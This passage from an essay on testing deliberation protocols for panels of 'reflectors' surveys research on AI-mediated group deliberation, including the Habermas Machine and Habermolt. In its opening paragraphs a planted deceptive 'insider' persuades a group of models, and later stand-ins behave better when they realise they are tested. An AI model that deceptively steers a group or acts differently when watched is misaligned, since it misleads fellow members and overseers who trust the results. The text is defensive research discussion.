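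Filters only partly helped, because the insider's messages were well formed and persuasive. A filter on a panel of reflectors would face the same difficulty. Training worked much better, didn't reduce accuracy when no insider was present, and also protected the group against a different attack. The insider had no effect when it could talk to only one member, either at the end of a chain or through a stubborn go-between. This is a reason to limit how many people each reflector can address at once.

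Reflectors could also practise by studying discussions in which someone fooled a panel, then learning how it happened. But this might make them suspicious of anyone persuasive, so designers should add a persuasive member who is honest and right, and check that the others still change their minds.

Tests that plant a deceptive member in a group also need a comparison with a less able honest member. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that adding a weaker model to a debate can make a stronger one do worse than it would without discussion. So if a planted member lowers a group's accuracy, some of the drop may come from incompetence rather than deceit.

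Researchers can run similar tests with people. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes an experiment in which 127 participants had to agree on descriptions of abstract figures. AI agents made up between 0% and 75% of each group, and in one condition they were unusually persistent. A panel's designers could use the same method to find out how many stubborn members it takes to change everyone else's views.

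### Public agreement and private judgement

In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues asked five different models whom a self-driving car should spare in 1,000 dilemmas. The models first voted privately, then debated for up to five rounds. They were unanimous in 36% of the dilemmas before the debate and 95% after it. Starting in the minority multiplied a model's odds of changing its vote by about 27.

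The researchers compared the votes with human preferences from the Moral Machine, an online survey that collected 40 million decisions about such dilemmas. On a scale where 0 means a perfect match, the average gap grew from 0.21 before the debates to 0.32 after them. The models had settled on simple rules, such as always saving humans over animals, while people's preferences were less absolute. Todorov and colleagues declined to call the group's verdicts morally worse, because people don't agree on the right answers. The people in the survey also hadn't deliberated, so a group that reasoned well might have moved away from their preferences too.

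The models voted privately only at the start. A final secret ballot would show whether the models that gave way had changed their views or merely stopped objecting. It couldn't distinguish persuasion from manipulation, since both change what a member privately believes. The designers should also poll members who said nothing. *Think-Before-Speak* (2026), which simulates private evaluation separately from public speech, argues that what people choose to say depends heavily on how they perceive the climate of the discussion.

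### The Habermas Machine and its successors

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published a large test of a protocol with human participants. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the German theorist Jürgen Habermas. Altogether, 5,734 people in the UK took part in the experiments, usually in groups of five that discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age. The participants never spoke to one another directly:

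1. Each participant privately wrote an opinion.
2. The AI drafted many possible group statements, predicted how each participant would rank them, and selected the best with a voting rule that stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote.
3. Participants ranked the selected statements and privately criticized the winner.
4. The AI revised the statement in response, and participants ranked the new versions.

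Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of trained human mediators 56% of the time. Groups also became less divided, in that the difference between the shares of members on each side of a question grew by about 8 percentage points. That difference didn't change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions.

The study included several checks that a panel could copy. To test whether participants liked the revised statements only because of the extra work they had put in, the researchers hid the criticisms from the AI in some cases. Participants preferred the versions that used their criticisms. The researchers also measured whether statements that leaned towards one side moved people to that side, and found no significant relationship. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average and had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Even so,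 participants' views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

None of this tested how the system handles dishonest participants. Tessler, Evans and colleagues later acknowledged, in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), that the system assumes people describe their opinions sincerely. They called for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, and asked whether people would still take part in good faith if the result had real political consequences.

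Critics have questioned the goal of using AI to produce consensus. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, raises doubts about the kind of agreement an AI consensus generator produces. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes the argument, Habermas didn't think that people should organize deliberation around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the system gives humans a secondary role. The danger for a panel is that a mediator rewarded for agreement will find wording that everyone accepts but each camp understands differently.

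*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), a successor, suggests that greater agreement can indeed mean less substance. The researchers built a public platform on which AI agents interview people, then write opinions, propose statements and rank those statements on the people's behalf. They compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using other language models as judges. So that presentation order wouldn't decide the result, they counted a preference between two statements only if the judge gave the same verdict with the order reversed. The statements that best represented the agents' views tended to be vague, and the most specific one was less representative.

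Habermolt also shows how a model of a person can diverge from that person. Opinions that the agents wrote on their own were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing their users about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion. When someone does revise one, the revision doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood them or they changed their mind. Anyone using a panel of modelled reflectors would need to distinguish these cases, because only a misunderstanding is a fault in the model.

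Other work uses AI before the discussion instead of during it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,173 people to groups of three. Before talking, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons, their assumptions and the other side's thinking, without arguing for a position. Others wrote answers to similar questions alone or watched an unrelated video. Discussion quality was 0.31 standard deviations higher in the chatbot groups than in the video groups, and 0.27 higher than in the groups whose members reflected alone.

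The researchers asked participants for their views at the start, after private reflection and after discussion. In the chatbot groups, opinions changed mainly during the reflection, while in the others they changed during the discussion. A panel that measured views only at the beginning and end would miss this difference. Another language model scored the discussions for qualities such as respect and the use of reasons, but those scores don't show that the participants reached better conclusions.

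### Testing without an answer key

On questions of value, the tests can detect instability and capture by a person or faction, but they can't show whether a stable conclusion is correct. If a panel picks M in every rerun and every speaking order, and no planted member can change the result, the designers know that M didn't win by chance or through one person's influence. But a panel of nine ancient Greeks might endorse slavery and still pass every test in the table.

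One partial substitute is to mix in factual questions with known answers. If a protocol lets one dishonest member talk the others out of a correct calculation, designers have little reason to trust it with a moral question. But good results on factual questions may not carry over to questions about final values, because a protocol could do well on the factual ones by relying on the panel to look up the answers.

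Designers can also ask the losing members whether the panel treated them fairly. Tessler and colleagues report that participants in the Habermas Machine study usually felt they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwanted pressure. A panel should examine the losers' answers separately, because winners have less to complain about. A loser might complain only to reopen the decision, and a successfully manipulated member might not complain at all. Reruns can help with the first problem. If camp C calls the same rules unfair when it loses and fair when it wins, it is probably objecting to the result.

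Another option is to measure whether people's preferences fit their reasons. *Künstliche Intelligenz wirkt vernünftig. Aber denkt sie wie wir?* (Veri 2026) describes an index that does this without requiring agreement or a correct answer. Roughly, two members should agree about the options as much as they agree about the considerations. If two reflectors share nearly all their reasons but support opposite policies, one of them may have missed something. A group of fanatics could still score well if their preferences fit their reasons.

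Designers could also compare a protocol's effects with those of a process they already trust. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) compared how language models changed users' views with how opinions had moved in Deliberative Polls. They found a positive association, which they take as a sign that the models' influence was broadly beneficial. The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* warns against aiming for a perfect match, but considers a zero or negative correlation a cause for concern. This seems the right way to assess a panel too, since its members might have good reasons to move further from their initial views than citizens do in a weekend.

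### How stand-ins differ from reflectors

All these tests assume that the stand-ins behave enough like the reflectors. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, model agents started from the answers that members of 100 human groups had given to a logic puzzle before discussing it. Where every person had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended up fully agreeing, compared with 85% of the model groups in ordinary chat mode and 96% in a mode with more reasoning. A protocol tested only on such models would seem much better at producing agreement than it is.

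The study also hid the agents' messages from one another. Agreement fell from 87% to 31% in chat mode, but only from 100% to 91% in reasoning mode, where the agents mostly reached the same answer without discussion. Designers should run this control before concluding that a protocol produces agreement among members.

Models can also do well because they recognize the question. With models in reasoning mode, 84% of groups agreed on the right answer to the well-known version of the puzzle. When neutral words replaced its letters and numbers, 25% agreed on the right answer and 74% on a wrong one. The new wording was also less natural, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference.

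On political questions, Veri compared 60 models with 190 citizens whose deliberations had made their reasoning more coherent. Only four models reproduced the citizens' patterns of reasoning in more than 60% of tests. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) distinguishes using AI agents as substitutes for people from using them to diagnose where agents and people differ. The second use seems safer. If a protocol fails with models, designers should investigate why, but success with models doesn't establish that it would work with people. Ordinary people are also imperfect stand-ins for idealized reflectors, because an hour's discussion may not reveal problems that take years to develop.

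Stand-ins and reflectors may also realize that they are being tested and behave better as a result. Designers could hide the tests, but reflectors might see through this, and deceiving them raises the same objections as the moral parliament's fake lottery. Designers could instead tell the reflectors that they will run the panel many times and choose one run at random to count. Members would then have reason to treat every run as real. This wouldn't work for runs with a planted liar, which the designers could never allow to count. Also, if the reflectors are faithful models of people, each extra run might mean another group of people who spend years on a decision that nobody uses.
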